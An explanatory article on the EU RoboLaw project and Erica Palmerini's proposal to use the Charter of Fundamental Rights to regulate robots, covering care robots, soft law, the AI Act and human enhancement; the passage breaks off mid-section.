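# Erica Palmerini, RoboLaw and fundamental rights as the basis for regulating robots

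## What RoboLaw was and how it approached robots

RoboLaw was a European research project on how the law should deal with robots. It ran from March 2012 to May 2014 and was coordinated by Erica Palmerini, an associate professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa who worked mainly on compensation for harm, medical law and the law of new technologies. The project's final product was the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (the Guidelines), a set of recommendations to European lawmakers dated 22 September 2014. The team's central claim was that lawmakers should use fundamental rights to decide which robots to restrain and which to help develop.

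### History, partners and texts

The collaboration between engineers and lawyers at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna began in 2009 with DustBot, a project to build self-driving robots that would collect sorted waste door to door in towns. One of them, DustCart, spent two months on trial in Peccioli, near Pisa. According to *Arriva il "libro bianco" sul "diritto robotico"*, the school's press release that launched RoboLaw, the trial left the lawyers with practical questions about how the highway code classifies such a machine, whether it needs insurance, and who pays if it causes damage.

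In that press release, the school promised to fill a "regulatory void". By the end of the project, the team saw the matter differently. Andrea Bertolini, a private-law researcher at Sant'Anna, wrote in *RoboLaw* (Robohub, 2014) that current law covers any robot from the moment it exists, because a judge who receives a claim has to decide it. In his view, a legislature that does nothing has still made a choice, since the old rules still reward some inventions and discourage others.

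The project cost €1,908,342, of which the EU paid €1,497,966, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the European Commission's project record. RoboLaw's *Project Description* shows that the partners planned for 24 months, but the project took 27.

| Partner | EU contribution | Main part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Pisa | €659,366 | Coordination; prostheses, care robots and (with Munich) surgical robots |
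| Tilburg University | €454,600 | Mapping of existing law; automated cars |
| University of Reading | €159,600 | Practical side of human enhancement |
| Ludwig Maximilian University, Munich | €143,278 | Ethics; surgical robots (with Pisa) |
| Humboldt University, Berlin | €81,122 | Early work on human enhancement |

Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and specialists in the social study of science worked on the project together. Humboldt was one of the four original partners. According to the *Final Report Summary* in CORDIS, the Commission's research database, Humboldt completed a report on human enhancement, which means using technology to give people abilities beyond restored or ordinary functioning. In March 2013 it also invited papers for a journal issue on the subject, then handed the lead to Munich, which was not an original partner, and Munich finished the issue. *Regulatory challenges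 of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), in which six members of the team revisited the Guidelines, does not list Humboldt as a partner.

Before writing the Guidelines, the researchers surveyed existing law in five areas: safety and consumer rules, liability, intellectual property, data protection, and the capacity to make contracts. They also worked through three test cases, drawing on the law of countries that included Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. They found no law written specifically for robots in the countries they studied, but much general law applied to them. A single robot might fall under rules on hazardous substances, product safety and electrical waste disposal over its life.

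The team presented the Guidelines at the European Parliament on 24 September 2014, two days after publishing them, according to a report in The Economist relayed by Siegel (2014) in *Robot jurisprudence*. Bertolini and Palmerini wrote "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe" (the Parliament paper) for the same occasion, and it appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). The Parliament paper and the project's final report summarize the Guidelines' reasoning.

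According to a footnote in the Parliament paper, Palmerini wrote chapter 2 on the choice of legal instruments, chapter 3 on fundamental rights, section 5.1 on healthcare robots and chapter 9 on human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the rest, including the refusal to define robots and the proposals on liability. The liability proposals are often the best-remembered part of the project, and they should not be credited to Palmerini alone.

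Mady Delvaux, who drafted the European Parliament's later report on civil-law rules for robots, first heard of the project at a workshop that autumn. She said in Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law* that its outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament".

### The Charter and whom it binds

The rights in question come mainly from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), which covers dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. According to the EUR-Lex glossary entry *Charter of Fundamental Rights*, it is broader than the older European Convention on Human Rights and includes data protection, bioethics and workers' social rights. Since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in December 2009, the Charter has had the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties, so an EU law that conflicts with it can be challenged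 in court.

Under Article 51, the Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and it binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law", as quoted in *Title VII General provisions* from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The article does not mention companies, such as those that build care robots. The Court of Justice has since let workers rely on a few Charter provisions directly against private employers, but as a rule the Charter affects manufacturers through legislation that complies with it. This suits RoboLaw's purpose fairly well, because Palmerini and her colleagues were advising legislators.

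The same article bars the EU from treating the Charter as a source of new powers. Even if the right to healthcare gives a strong reason to support surgical robots, the EU must find its power to act elsewhere in its treaties. Palmerini pointed to the treaty article on public health and to the free movement of goods, which becomes harder when each country sets different requirements for the same device.

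Few Charter rights are absolute. Article 52 allows a right to be limited if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a legitimate objective and is proportionate, meaning it goes no further than the objective requires. For example, a robot that records video in a patient's bedroom interferes with privacy, and the legal question is whether the recording serves the patient's health and whether less recording would be enough. Lenaerts (2012), in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*, discusses how to interpret each of Article 52's conditions.

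Article 52 also separates rights from "principles". A person can go to court over a right, but under the text published by FRA, courts may use a principle only to interpret laws that implement it and to rule on their legality. The official explanations to the Charter give Article 25, on the elderly, and Article 26, on people with disabilities, as examples of principles. This is awkward for RoboLaw because Palmerini relied on both articles when she argued for robots that help people live independently. A legislator who wants to encourage such robots could cite these articles in support, but nobody could use them alone to make a government provide one.

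### Hard law and soft law

Hard law is binding legislation. Soft law consists of codes, standards and guidelines that nobody has to follow but that still influence conduct and sometimes judges. For example, if a robot injures someone, a court may look to an industry safety standard to decide whether the manufacturer took enough care.

The original research proposal centred on the choice between hard and soft law, which Palmerini discussed in chapter 2 of the Parliament paper. She saw two reasons to favour soft law for robots. Research teams work across borders, where international standards are easier to apply than national statutes. Robots also change quickly, and a technical body can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament.

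Palmerini objects to relying on soft law alone. An international code has to fit many legal systems, so its drafters tend to write either general statements that nobody will object to or detailed technical rules about safety. Both leave out a robot's effect on someone's dignity or privacy. Compliance is voluntary, so a manufacturer has little certainty about what competitors will do or what a court will accept. The bodies that write standards are largely private and may put their members' interests first. Leenes and colleagues drew the firmer conclusion that soft law can only complement a framework of rights.

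Palmerini recommended a mix of soft law and binding rules. She proposed a non-binding European code for general guidance, modelled on the code of conduct for nanotechnology research that the European Commission had recommended in 2008. She thought liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications could require binding EU rules. She also suggested that any product made in accordance with the code "should be considered both safe and ethically acceptable". This is hard to reconcile with her own objection that soft law is seldom specific about ethics, since the code would need to be specific to support such a presumption.

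Bertolini added an economic reason for acting at European level. If European rules are too strict, he argued in the Parliament paper, companies elsewhere will develop the robots anyway, and Europeans will later buy machines built to foreign standards. He named China and South Korea. South Korea had passed a law in 2008 to promote intelligent robots. The argument is weaker for products that need approval before sale, since importers must meet European requirements too. Bertolini conceded in a footnote that an effective ban on later use would change the result, though he doubted a ban would hold once the public wanted the product.

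### Responsible research and innovation

The second idea that RoboLaw took from EU policy is responsible research and innovation. It addresses a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, regulators can still change its course but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, changing it is expensive or impossible. Responsible research and innovation is meant to bring ethical and social questions into the work while designers can still act on the answers, usually by involving the people the technology will affect.

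The policy essentially requires innovation to be ethically acceptable and directed at the needs of society. Palmerini used the Charter to interpret both requirements. A robot is ethically acceptable if it complies with the values in the Charter. It serves society's needs if it advances goals such as equality of opportunity and solidarity, above all for people who are poor or vulnerable. A robot that does this may deserve favourable legal treatment. Fundamental rights therefore have a protective role, as grounds for limits, and a guiding role, as grounds for support.

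The policy also affected how the team worked. It sent questionnaires to manufacturers, insurers, trade unions, surgeons and associations of users, and held three meetings with selected groups, in Reading, Munich and Pisa. The Munich meeting included car companies and associations of "cyborgs", people who have technology in their bodies. Participation was mainly by invitation, which leaves the exercise open to a criticism by Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens, cited by Leenes and colleagues themselves, that more powerful groups influence what everyone else takes the problem to be.

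### Why the project refused a definition and a robot code

A law about robots would normally begin by defining them, but in chapter 4 of the Parliament paper Bertolini found that every available definition failed. The dictionary describes a machine that looks like a human being and walks or talks, which excludes robot vacuum cleaners and industrial arms. Researchers' definitions are more precise, but each fits its author's own field and contradicts the others. Autonomy does not separate robots from other machines either, since a surgical robot has little of it and follows the surgeon's hands, while a cash dispenser operates unattended and nobody calls it a robot. Bertolini argued that the definitions fail because "robot" comes from science fiction, where it meant forced labour, and has never had a technical meaning in engineering or law.

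The project therefore placed each machine along five dimensions, which Leenes and colleagues list as follows:

1. nature, or what the robot is made of, which may be metal, biological material or nothing but software;
2. autonomy, from full control by a human operator to none;
3. task, the job or service that the robot performs;
4. operative environment, the setting in which people use it;
5. human-robot interaction, the relationship between the robot and the people around it.

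The dimensions are useful because the legal problems vary with them. The environment is one example. An industrial robot works in an orderly factory among trained staff, so its safety depends mostly on the machine. In a private home, where nobody has been trained, safety depends on how the person and the machine behave together, so rules written for factories would miss much of the danger.

Team members kept looking for a feature common to all robots. In 2017 Leenes and colleagues suggested that a robot is a thing that can carry out a program, and they accepted that this definition includes an ordinary traffic light. The definition may well be correct, but it would be unworkable as the basis for a statute because it would cover almost every electronic device.

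Bertolini also argued that even a good definition of a robot would not justify a single robot code, because no technical feature is enough to call for special rules. A robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both operate without supervision, but only the car raises serious questions. Two very different machines can also share a legal problem and need different answers to it, as cars and artificial limbs do with liability. He allowed one exception in principle, a machine that could set its own goals, which might force lawyers to ask whether it was still a product. In 2014 he regarded such a machine as science fiction and thought that people who want useful robots had no reason to build one.

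The final report took a middle position. It argued that robotics is too varied for anyone to say that existing law can handle all of it, or that it needs a *lex robotica*, a body of law of its own. Some applications need new, narrow rules, but for many others a sensible adaptation of current law is enough.

A rule written for one device gives its manufacturer exact requirements but goes out of date when the device changes, while a rule that names no technology lasts longer but gives less certainty. Leenes and colleagues treat this as a persistent dilemma of technology regulation, and the case-by-case method does not remove it. Palmerini's remedy was to apply the Charter to all robots, even where the specific rules differ. EU legislation can still deal with a theme such as liability across several technologies.

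### Four applications and an order of work

The Guidelines apply the method to automated cars, surgical robots, care robots, and prostheses together with exoskeletons, which people wear to support movement. Bertolini wrote in Robohub that the team chose these technologies for their novelty, relevance and likely effect on society, but also had to consider its own engineers' expertise. The team left out drones and military robots because of the limits of that expertise.

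He maintained that the method would work for any robotic device, but the four applications selected are a weak test of that claim. Three are in healthcare, where the benefit to patients is easy to see and the Charter offers plenty of support, and the fourth could reduce road deaths. Including a surveillance drone or a weapon would have shown whether the method can also lead to rejecting a device.

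In each chapter of the Guidelines, engineers first describe how the technology works and what still limits it. An ethical analysis follows, then a legal analysis of existing rules and the behaviour they encourage, and finally recommendations. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini explicitly put fundamental rights near the start, saying that the regulator should first identify the issues in the light of human rights documents and only then decide whether to favour or discourage the application.

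Together, these accounts give a regulator four steps. For a care robot, the regulator would first establish what the machine does in the home and what data it collects. The regulator would then identify the rights it affects, including the user's privacy and interest in living independently. The third step is an ethical analysis of questions that a list of rights may not settle, such as whether the robot will leave its user more isolated. Finally, the regulator would choose a rule, and would also have to consider the state of the market, the effect on competition, and whether the technology could have military uses.

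## Checking a robot against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights

Once a regulator knows what a robot does, RoboLaw's next step is to work out which fundamental rights the robot affects and whether it helps or harms them. Palmerini explained the reasoning in chapter 3 of the Parliament paper. Every member state has already accepted a common set of values, written down in the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights, so a regulator has a standard for judging robots before any law on robots exists.

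### The protective and guiding roles

In the protective role, the regulator identifies the rights that a robot might infringe and looks for ways to prevent this. Palmerini wanted manufacturers to inform users about the robot's risks and, where possible, to build safeguards into it. One such safeguard would be a camera that deletes its images after a minute. If neither design nor information can prevent the harm, she thought the responsible course was not to produce the robot, and that a legal ban or moratorium could support that choice.

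This order makes prohibition a last resort, which fits the Charter, because a ban limits rights too. In *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, an article produced by RoboLaw, Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013) point out that Article 13 protects scientific research and Article 16 the freedom to run a business. A government that bans a robot therefore has to meet the conditions of Article 52, including proportionality, as it would if it flew a surveillance drone over a town.

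Some robots create threats that nobody foresaw when the rights were written. Palmerini proposed passing special rules or extending an existing right through "inventive interpretation", and she cited work on criminal attacks against implants. Koops and colleagues suggest that the right to integrity of the person in Article 3 may have to extend to implants, because people soon come to feel that a built-in device is part of themselves. They add that the extended right becomes harder to apply when the implant communicates with equipment outside the body.

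The guiding role of these rights is to identify which robots are worth having. Palmerini argued that a robot which helps to fulfil a fundamental right should enjoy "a favourable regime", so that companies have a reason to develop it. Her main example was healthcare, where an ageing population needs more care, carers are in short supply, and private investors do not find the sector attractive enough.

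This part of the argument has a gap. A robot that serves a right is desirable, but a government could often serve the same right in another way, for instance by paying more human carers. The Charter gives no reason to prefer the robot. To justify favourable rules, a regulator also needs evidence that the robot would do the job better or more cheaply, or that too few people will be available to do it.

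### Which rights are at stake

The Charter groups its rights into chapters called titles. Palmerini named four of them (dignity, equality, solidarity and justice) and the ban on discrimination in Article 21. From these she derived a list of specific rights: identity and privacy, the rights of elderly people, the integration of people with disabilities, healthcare and consumer protection. Koops and colleagues went through the Charter in more detail. The table combines the main entries on their map with Palmerini's list.

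| Charter provision | How it bears on robots | On Palmerini's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, dignity | Replacing human carers on a large scale | Through its title |
| Article 3, integrity of the person | Consent to implants, and the freedom to have them | Through its title |
| Articles 7 and 8, private life and personal data | What robots record in homes and streets | By number |
| Article 10, freedom of thought | Prostheses that respond to brain signals | No |
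| Articles 13 and 16, science and business | Limits on restricting research and sales | No |
| Article 17, property | The owner's right to keep a robot | No |
| Article 21, non-discrimination | Treatment of people with and without bionic limbs | By number |
| Articles 25 and 26, elderly people and people with disabilities | Robots that support independence and social life | By number |
| Article 31, working conditions | Safety of staff who work beside industrial robots | Through its title |
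| Article 35, healthcare | Access to medical robots | By number |
| Article 37, environment | Disposal of old robots | Through its title |
| Article 38, consumer protection | Behaviour that the buyer was not warned about | By number |
| Article 47, effective remedy | Official decisions based on opaque software | Through its title |

Palmerini took only privacy and data protection from the Charter's title on freedoms. Her list therefore leaves out the rights of the people who invent, sell and own robots. She treated innovation as a policy goal rather than a right. A regulator who used her list alone would probably underestimate the legal case against a ban.

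Autonomy is also missing from the table, although much of the debate about care robots concerns it. The Charter has no title or article on autonomy. Koops and colleagues call it a fundamental value and derive it from several rights. Article 3 requires consent before anyone interferes with a person's body, and lets people develop their own physical and mental abilities. Articles 25 and 26 protect the independence of elderly and disabled people. Privacy gives people some control over what others see and know about them.

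These sources can lead to different answers. A robot could free a man from relying on his daughter, which serves his independence, but also stop him from leaving his chair when its software predicts a fall, which overrides his choice. The claim that this robot "promotes autonomy" is too vague to be useful, so the regulator has to name the right involved.

### A care robot under the test

Suppose a robot works in an elderly woman's home. It fetches objects, reminds her to take her medicine, lifts her out of bed and watches for falls.

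Article 25 recognizes the right of elderly people to live in dignity and independence and to take part in social and cultural life. Article 26 contains a similar provision for people with disabilities. Koops and colleagues conclude that both groups might have "strong claims" to use such robots, and that governments may have a duty to encourage their development and help pay for them. Calling these claims strong goes too far, since both articles are only principles in the sense of Article 52.

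Article 35, on healthcare, gives less direct support. Koops and colleagues apply it to medical robots and think governments should provide access to them. Palmerini counted care robots as part of healthcare, so she relied on the article for them too. It fits the medicine reminders and the monitoring of the woman's health quite well, but has little to do with fetching her slippers.

Privacy is a reason both for and against using the robot. Some people would rather have a machine than a person help them in the bath or on the toilet, and a robot that can lift the woman spares her from needing her husband's help at embarrassing moments. But the robot needs cameras and sensors to find its way around, and much of what it collects will be sensitive information about her health. Poor security could also lead to physical harm. Koops and colleagues cite a warning from research on household robots that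 an attacker could make a robot trip an unsteady person or play noises that confuse someone with dementia.

The Charter test produces fairly definite results here. Constant video surveillance fails the necessity test in Article 52 if a system that assesses movement without transmitting images would detect falls just as well. The robot could also knock and wait to be invited into a room. Consent is harder to judge because, if the woman has dementia, her family may agree on her behalf to monitoring that she would have refused.

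The test is least definite on human contact. The Charter contains no right to company, so an objection has to rest on dignity or on the reference to social life in Article 25. Koops and colleagues suggest that leaving elderly people to robots on a large scale, with one short human visit a fortnight to check that the machines work, might "perhaps" undermine dignity. Few people would defend that arrangement, but the Charter gives little guidance on the more likely case of a daughter who now visits twice a week instead of every day.

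The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow, whom Koops and colleagues cite, argue that people experience their autonomy partly through having another human being take their decisions seriously, even small ones, and that a robot that obeys orders does not give them this. But a robot can also make someone less dependent on relatives, and care may become something relatives choose to give. Grandchildren may visit more often because they want to play with the robot. Koops and colleagues present these effects as possibilities, and only studies of households that use such robots could establish which are common.

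They conclude that the effect of a care robot depends on how people use it, so no general rule can settle whether care robots comply with fundamental rights. This is a problem for the guiding role Palmerini gave to rights, which was to select applications for favourable treatment. If the same type of robot can support one person's independence and isolate another, favouring the whole type will reward bad products along with good ones. The favourable rules would need conditions, for example on what the robot records or how the care provider uses it.

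### Rights that conflict and rights that change

Palmerini described the rights that robots must not infringe as "intangible", or untouchable. That may be true of dignity, which Article 1 declares inviolable, but the law can limit most of the others. The Charter also does not rank the rights for cases where they conflict. Koops and colleagues expect robots to make such conflicts more frequent, because a machine that creates new ways to fulfil one right often weakens another. For example, an industrial robot can take over a dangerous job but also increase surveillance of the remaining staff.

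Engineers cannot remove every conflict through design. A care robot could restrain a person who starts to climb onto a chair, which protects her from a fall but overrides her decision. The designer has to choose how the robot will respond before it is sold, without knowing whether the buyer will be frail and confused or just old. Koops and colleagues therefore want public debate about such choices, followed by decisions in law.

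The lack of a ranking does not defeat Palmerini's argument, because constitutional courts regularly deal with conflicting rights, usually by examining whether the limit on each one is proportionate. But without a ranking, the Charter helps a regulator identify the right questions more often than it helps answer them, and two careful regulators could reach different conclusions about the same robot.

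Technology can also change what people take a right to mean. Once a robot can lift an elderly man, he may come to value privacy more than the human contact that came with his wife's help. Koops and colleagues call this mutual shaping. They expect rights to influence robots more at first, and robots to influence rights more over time. If so, a regulator in twenty years could approve a robot under standards that earlier robots helped to loosen.

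Palmerini's idea of extending rights to new threats covers only part of this problem, since it concerns changes that lawyers make on purpose. Koops and colleagues describe an example of such a change, an Italian case that gave legal effect to the wishes of a patient who communicated through an electronic device. The patient had end-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis. The device had to be suitable and regularly checked, its use had to be proportionate to the patient's condition, and two witnesses had to confirm that the statements came from the patient. A gradual loss of interest in human contact would happen without anyone considering the change or setting limits to it, and Koops and colleagues argue that society should not let technology alter its values without reflection.

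### What the EU has the power to do

Because the Charter gives the EU no new powers, Palmerini's case for European action was harder to make for some subjects than for healthcare. In her chapter on human enhancement, she admitted that the subject appeared to fall outside the EU's direct competence, and argued instead that differing national rules would cause trouble for trade.

Later case law suggests that the limit is tighter than it looked in 2014. Delfino (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Fundamental Rights*, discusses a Court of Justice judgment of March 2021 about a worker unlawfully dismissed in a collective redundancy. The EU directive on such redundancies deals with consulting staff and notifying the authorities. It imposes no obligation about the remedy for an unlawful dismissal, so the Court held that the Charter did not apply to the remedy. Delfino sees this as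 a departure from earlier judgments and expects it to weaken the Charter in national law.

By the same reasoning, the Charter would apply to only part of the care robot's case. It covers the safety of the machine and the use of personal data because EU law regulates both. The test leaves most open the question of how often a human carer visits. The EU has little power to answer that question because it is mostly a matter for national care systems, and the Charter would apply to it only if an EU law imposed an obligation on that point.

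### Soft law as a bridge

Koops and colleagues propose using soft law to turn abstract rights into practical decisions. Courts that lack a specific rule usually compare a new case with older ones, which becomes unsatisfactory as robots raise more new issues. Shared guidelines could suggest an answer to judges. Market pressure would help enforce the guidelines, because buyers treat compliance as a sign of quality. For care robots, Koops and colleagues recommend separate guidelines for different settings and functions.

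Palmerini doubted that existing standards bodies would do this work. She acknowledged that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes useful safety standards for robots, but thought safety was, and should be, its main focus. ISO's standard for personal care robots, which was new when she wrote, supports her point because it sets out safety requirements.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Palmerini also wanted a European code for robotics, and Koops and colleagues had in mind guidelines that many groups would help to write, not just engineers on a technical committee. Her warning is about who writes the rules and what they know. A technical committee can specify how long a robot may store images, but it has no special competence to decide how much human company a person needs. If it avoids the subject, a manufacturer may follow every standard and still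 sell a robot that leaves people isolated.

### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives this old dispute practical importance. Article 1 states several aims: a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the Charter. According to Delfino, the Commission based its 2021 proposal mainly on the EU's power over the internal market, and the proposal absorbed much of an earlier European Parliament text on robotics and AI. RoboLaw had influenced the Parliament's work on robots, but this is not enough to show that the Act's approach came from Palmerini.

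The EU AI Act gives fundamental rights much of the protective role that Palmerini called for. It bans some practices, including AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, and it sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Rights have a much weaker role in guiding innovation. The Act supports innovation mostly according to a company's size or through supervised test schemes, and this support depends little on whether a product helps to fulfil a right.

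Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to Palmerini's test. It requires certain organizations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It makes sense to give this duty to the system's user, who knows more than its manufacturer about the people it affects.

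However, Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and access to public benefits. A robot that is high-risk because it is a regulated product is not covered unless it also has a listed function, such as emotion recognition. For example, a care home could have to assess software that recognises its residents' emotions without having to assess a robot that lifts them.

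The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, further changed how the AI Act applies to robots. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). An online commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, explains that the amendment takes machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write the main high-risk requirements into the EU's separate regulation on machinery. The commentary's list of provisions that the Commission must carry over does not include Article 27.

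The main dates, as of December 2026, are as follows:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Most general rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans added by the Omnibus, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including the Article 27 assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, and the new machinery requirements | 2 August 2028 |

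The later dates are partly due to delays in technical standards. A high-risk system that follows the EU's "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies, which Palmerini had named in 2014, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

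It is too early to tell whether the remaining standards will neglect fundamental rights, as one would expect from Palmerini's warning, but there is reason to worry. Product-safety methods work best when a hazard is much the same for every user and a laboratory can measure it before sale, as with a motor that overheats. Interference with a right depends more on circumstances. A camera may be justified in the home of someone who falls every week but excessive in the home of someone who never falls. A standard can require an off switch, but someone who knows the household still has to decide when to use it.

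Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act already overregulates and places too heavy a burden on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Detailed standards on privacy, dignity and isolation would answer Palmerini's concern, but they would probably add to the burden Raposo wants to reduce.

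## Analysing the ethics of a robot and of human enhancement

RoboLaw's next step, an ethical analysis, deals with questions that the Charter test leaves open, such as how much human company a care robot may replace. The team developed a method for this analysis in a project report, deliverable D5.5. According to the final report in CORDIS, the researchers wanted ethics to influence the content of the legal proposals, so they did not treat it as a separate exercise for specialists.

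### The method in D5.5

Under D5.5, ethical analysis starts from a particular use in a particular setting. A regulator would examine, say, a monitoring robot in the home of a man with early dementia before drawing any conclusion about care robots in general. The team rejected the familiar approach in applied ethics of choosing a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and working out what it implies for a machine.

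The analyst then maps the debate about that use, reading both the academic literature and the public discussion because the two raise different concerns. They must record people's assumptions as well as their conclusions. Leenes and colleagues point out that films and novels strongly influence what the public expects of robots, and that many people feel threatened by the idea of machines replacing nurses or drivers.

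The analyst also looks for the values built into the design, which RoboLaw's Munich team listed among the key elements of the research on its project page, *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*. Leenes and colleagues give the example of a smart home for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps turned off automatically if he left them on for some time, but he could override this. Without the override, the system would have protected him but taken away his control over his own kitchen. Describing such a choice shows that it isn't purely technical and lets the people affected say whether they want it.

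The final stage is democratic deliberation, in which people with different interests and moral views discuss what to do. The analysis prepares for this discussion but does not decide its outcome.

Researchers at Tilburg who studied automated cars concluded that safety matters, but so do comfort, the pleasure of driving, freedom, privacy and equality, and that a society might want to prioritise one of these in some circumstances. Leenes and colleagues add that the same car can reduce the autonomy of someone who enjoys driving and increase that of a blind person, who can now travel alone by car. A regulator who looked only at accident figures would miss both effects, and might not understand why people refuse a safer car.

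The finding is more convincing as an account of what people value than as a guide to what the law should allow. Someone who insists on driving for pleasure also endangers pedestrians, who get none of that pleasure. A method without a general normative framework can show this conflict but cannot resolve it.

### What consultation can show

RoboLaw sent questionnaires to ten categories of stakeholder, including standards bodies, the military and employers with robots in their factories. At its three meetings between June 2013 and January 2014, participants discussed which technologies and services most needed legal and ethical attention. The meetings were therefore better suited to setting priorities than to measuring public opinion.

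Consultation is most useful for finding facts that outsiders miss. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini reported that interviews with doctors had revealed a lack of proper training and certification for robotic surgery. Any surgeon whose hospital owned a robot could operate with it, regardless of experience. The team therefore recommended a European certificate with a final examination.

A survey is less reliable on questions of value than on practical matters such as training. If ten surgeons agree that their training was poor, that is good evidence of a gap in training, but their agreement that patients do not mind the robot would be weak evidence about patients. RoboLaw's only professional users were surgeons, and people with severe dementia could hardly have completed a questionnaire, so others had to speak for them. Even a perfect survey would only show what people accept now, which may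 differ from what they should accept.

Leenes and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that stakeholders describe a technology in ways that favour their position, and they cite research on drone regulation in Canada, where civil society groups were absent from the process. They also suggest that regulators should sometimes try to change public attitudes that rest on confused debates. This is risky because a government that wants to promote robots has an interest in which attitudes are judged confused.

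Later EU-funded research also combined consultation with concern for rights. The SIENNA project (2021), which studied technologies with a high impact on human rights, used stakeholders' views to develop a general method for ethical analysis.

### The Munich group and the enhancement debate

Much of RoboLaw's philosophical work came from a group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Fiorella Battaglia, Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nikil Mukerji edited RoboLaw's *Rethinking Responsibility in Science and Technology* (2014). The book starts from the premise that the idea of responsibility stays the same even as the circumstances in which people hold each other responsible change. For example, a patient with a preventable injury from robotic surgery still expects someone to answer for it, but it may be harder to tell whether that should be the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer. Bertolini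 contributed a chapter on robots and liability.

The group's other main subject was human enhancement. For years the debate had been between transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and bioconservatives, who think that altering human nature is wrong or dangerous. Battaglia and Carnevale tried to get beyond these "sterile disputes" in *Epistemological and Moral Challenges with Human Enhancement* (2014), which introduced a special issue of the philosophy journal Humana.Mente and drew on their report for RoboLaw. They criticised the debate for relying on an ambiguous notion of the "natural" and for centring on naive speculation about technology.

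The special issue of Humana.Mente (2014) used concrete examples, rather than a new definition of enhancement, to examine how things as different as a prosthesis, a drug and an implant could all be enhancements.

In the same issue, Mukerji and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Towards a Moderate Stance on Human Enhancement*, opposed both rejecting and endorsing enhancement outright. They wanted to judge each case separately and argued that the same considerations can support either side. Fairness, for instance, counts against a memory drug that only rich students can afford, but in favour of one that helps weaker students catch up. Their advice to weigh the reasons for and against is sensible, but it gives regulators little help when reasonable people weigh them differently.

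The project's report on enhancement, by researchers in Berlin and Munich, left that judgment to public debate, arguing that experts alone are "partial actors". In chapter 9 of the Parliament paper, Palmerini repeated this argument in nearly the same words and cited the Humana.Mente issue. Unlike the report, she also wanted the law to set limits.

### Therapy and enhancement

Limits on human enhancement usually start from the distinction between enhancement and therapy, which only restores health or normal functioning. Palmerini thought this distinction unstable. It relies on an objective medical concept of health and a scientific definition of normal functioning, but what counts as healthy or normal differs between cultures and changes over time. Some treatments also leave patients better off than normal.

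Leenes and colleagues give an example of a device that is both therapy and enhancement. Neil Harbisson, who cannot see colour, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. It compensates for his condition, but it also lets him perceive colours outside the range of human vision.

Palmerini still thought regulators could not abandon the distinction, because health services and insurers use it to decide what to pay for. The distinction also affected safety law. In 2014, medical devices had to meet strict European rules, but she found no equivalent rules for enhancement devices. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices partly closed this gap by covering a list of products without a medical purpose, including some brain stimulation equipment.

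The way people describe the distinction affects the rules they propose. Leenes and colleagues take four descriptions from work by Koops:

| Enhancement described as | What the regulator then tries to do |
|---|---|
| A different territory from therapy | Draw the boundary and place each device on one side |
| The bottom of a slippery slope | Stop the move away from therapy |
| A product spreading beyond its original purpose | Find a proper legal basis for the new use, perhaps by adapting medical rules |
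| A lifestyle choice | Leave it alone unless it endangers health or safety |

D5.5 also discusses the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who built on the work of Amartya Sen, as a way to avoid the distinction between therapy and enhancement. Under this approach, a regulator would ask whether a device gives people more real freedom to live as they wish, whatever their medical condition. This works well for Harbisson's antenna. But Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is a general normative framework, which D5.5 was meant to avoid.

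### Choice, pressure and dignity

If the line between therapy and enhancement is unclear, a regulator might let adults decide for themselves. Palmerini took this option seriously, noting that people were starting to see changing their bodies as a right, part of the freedom to construct their own identities, and that fundamental rights might expand to include access to enhancement.

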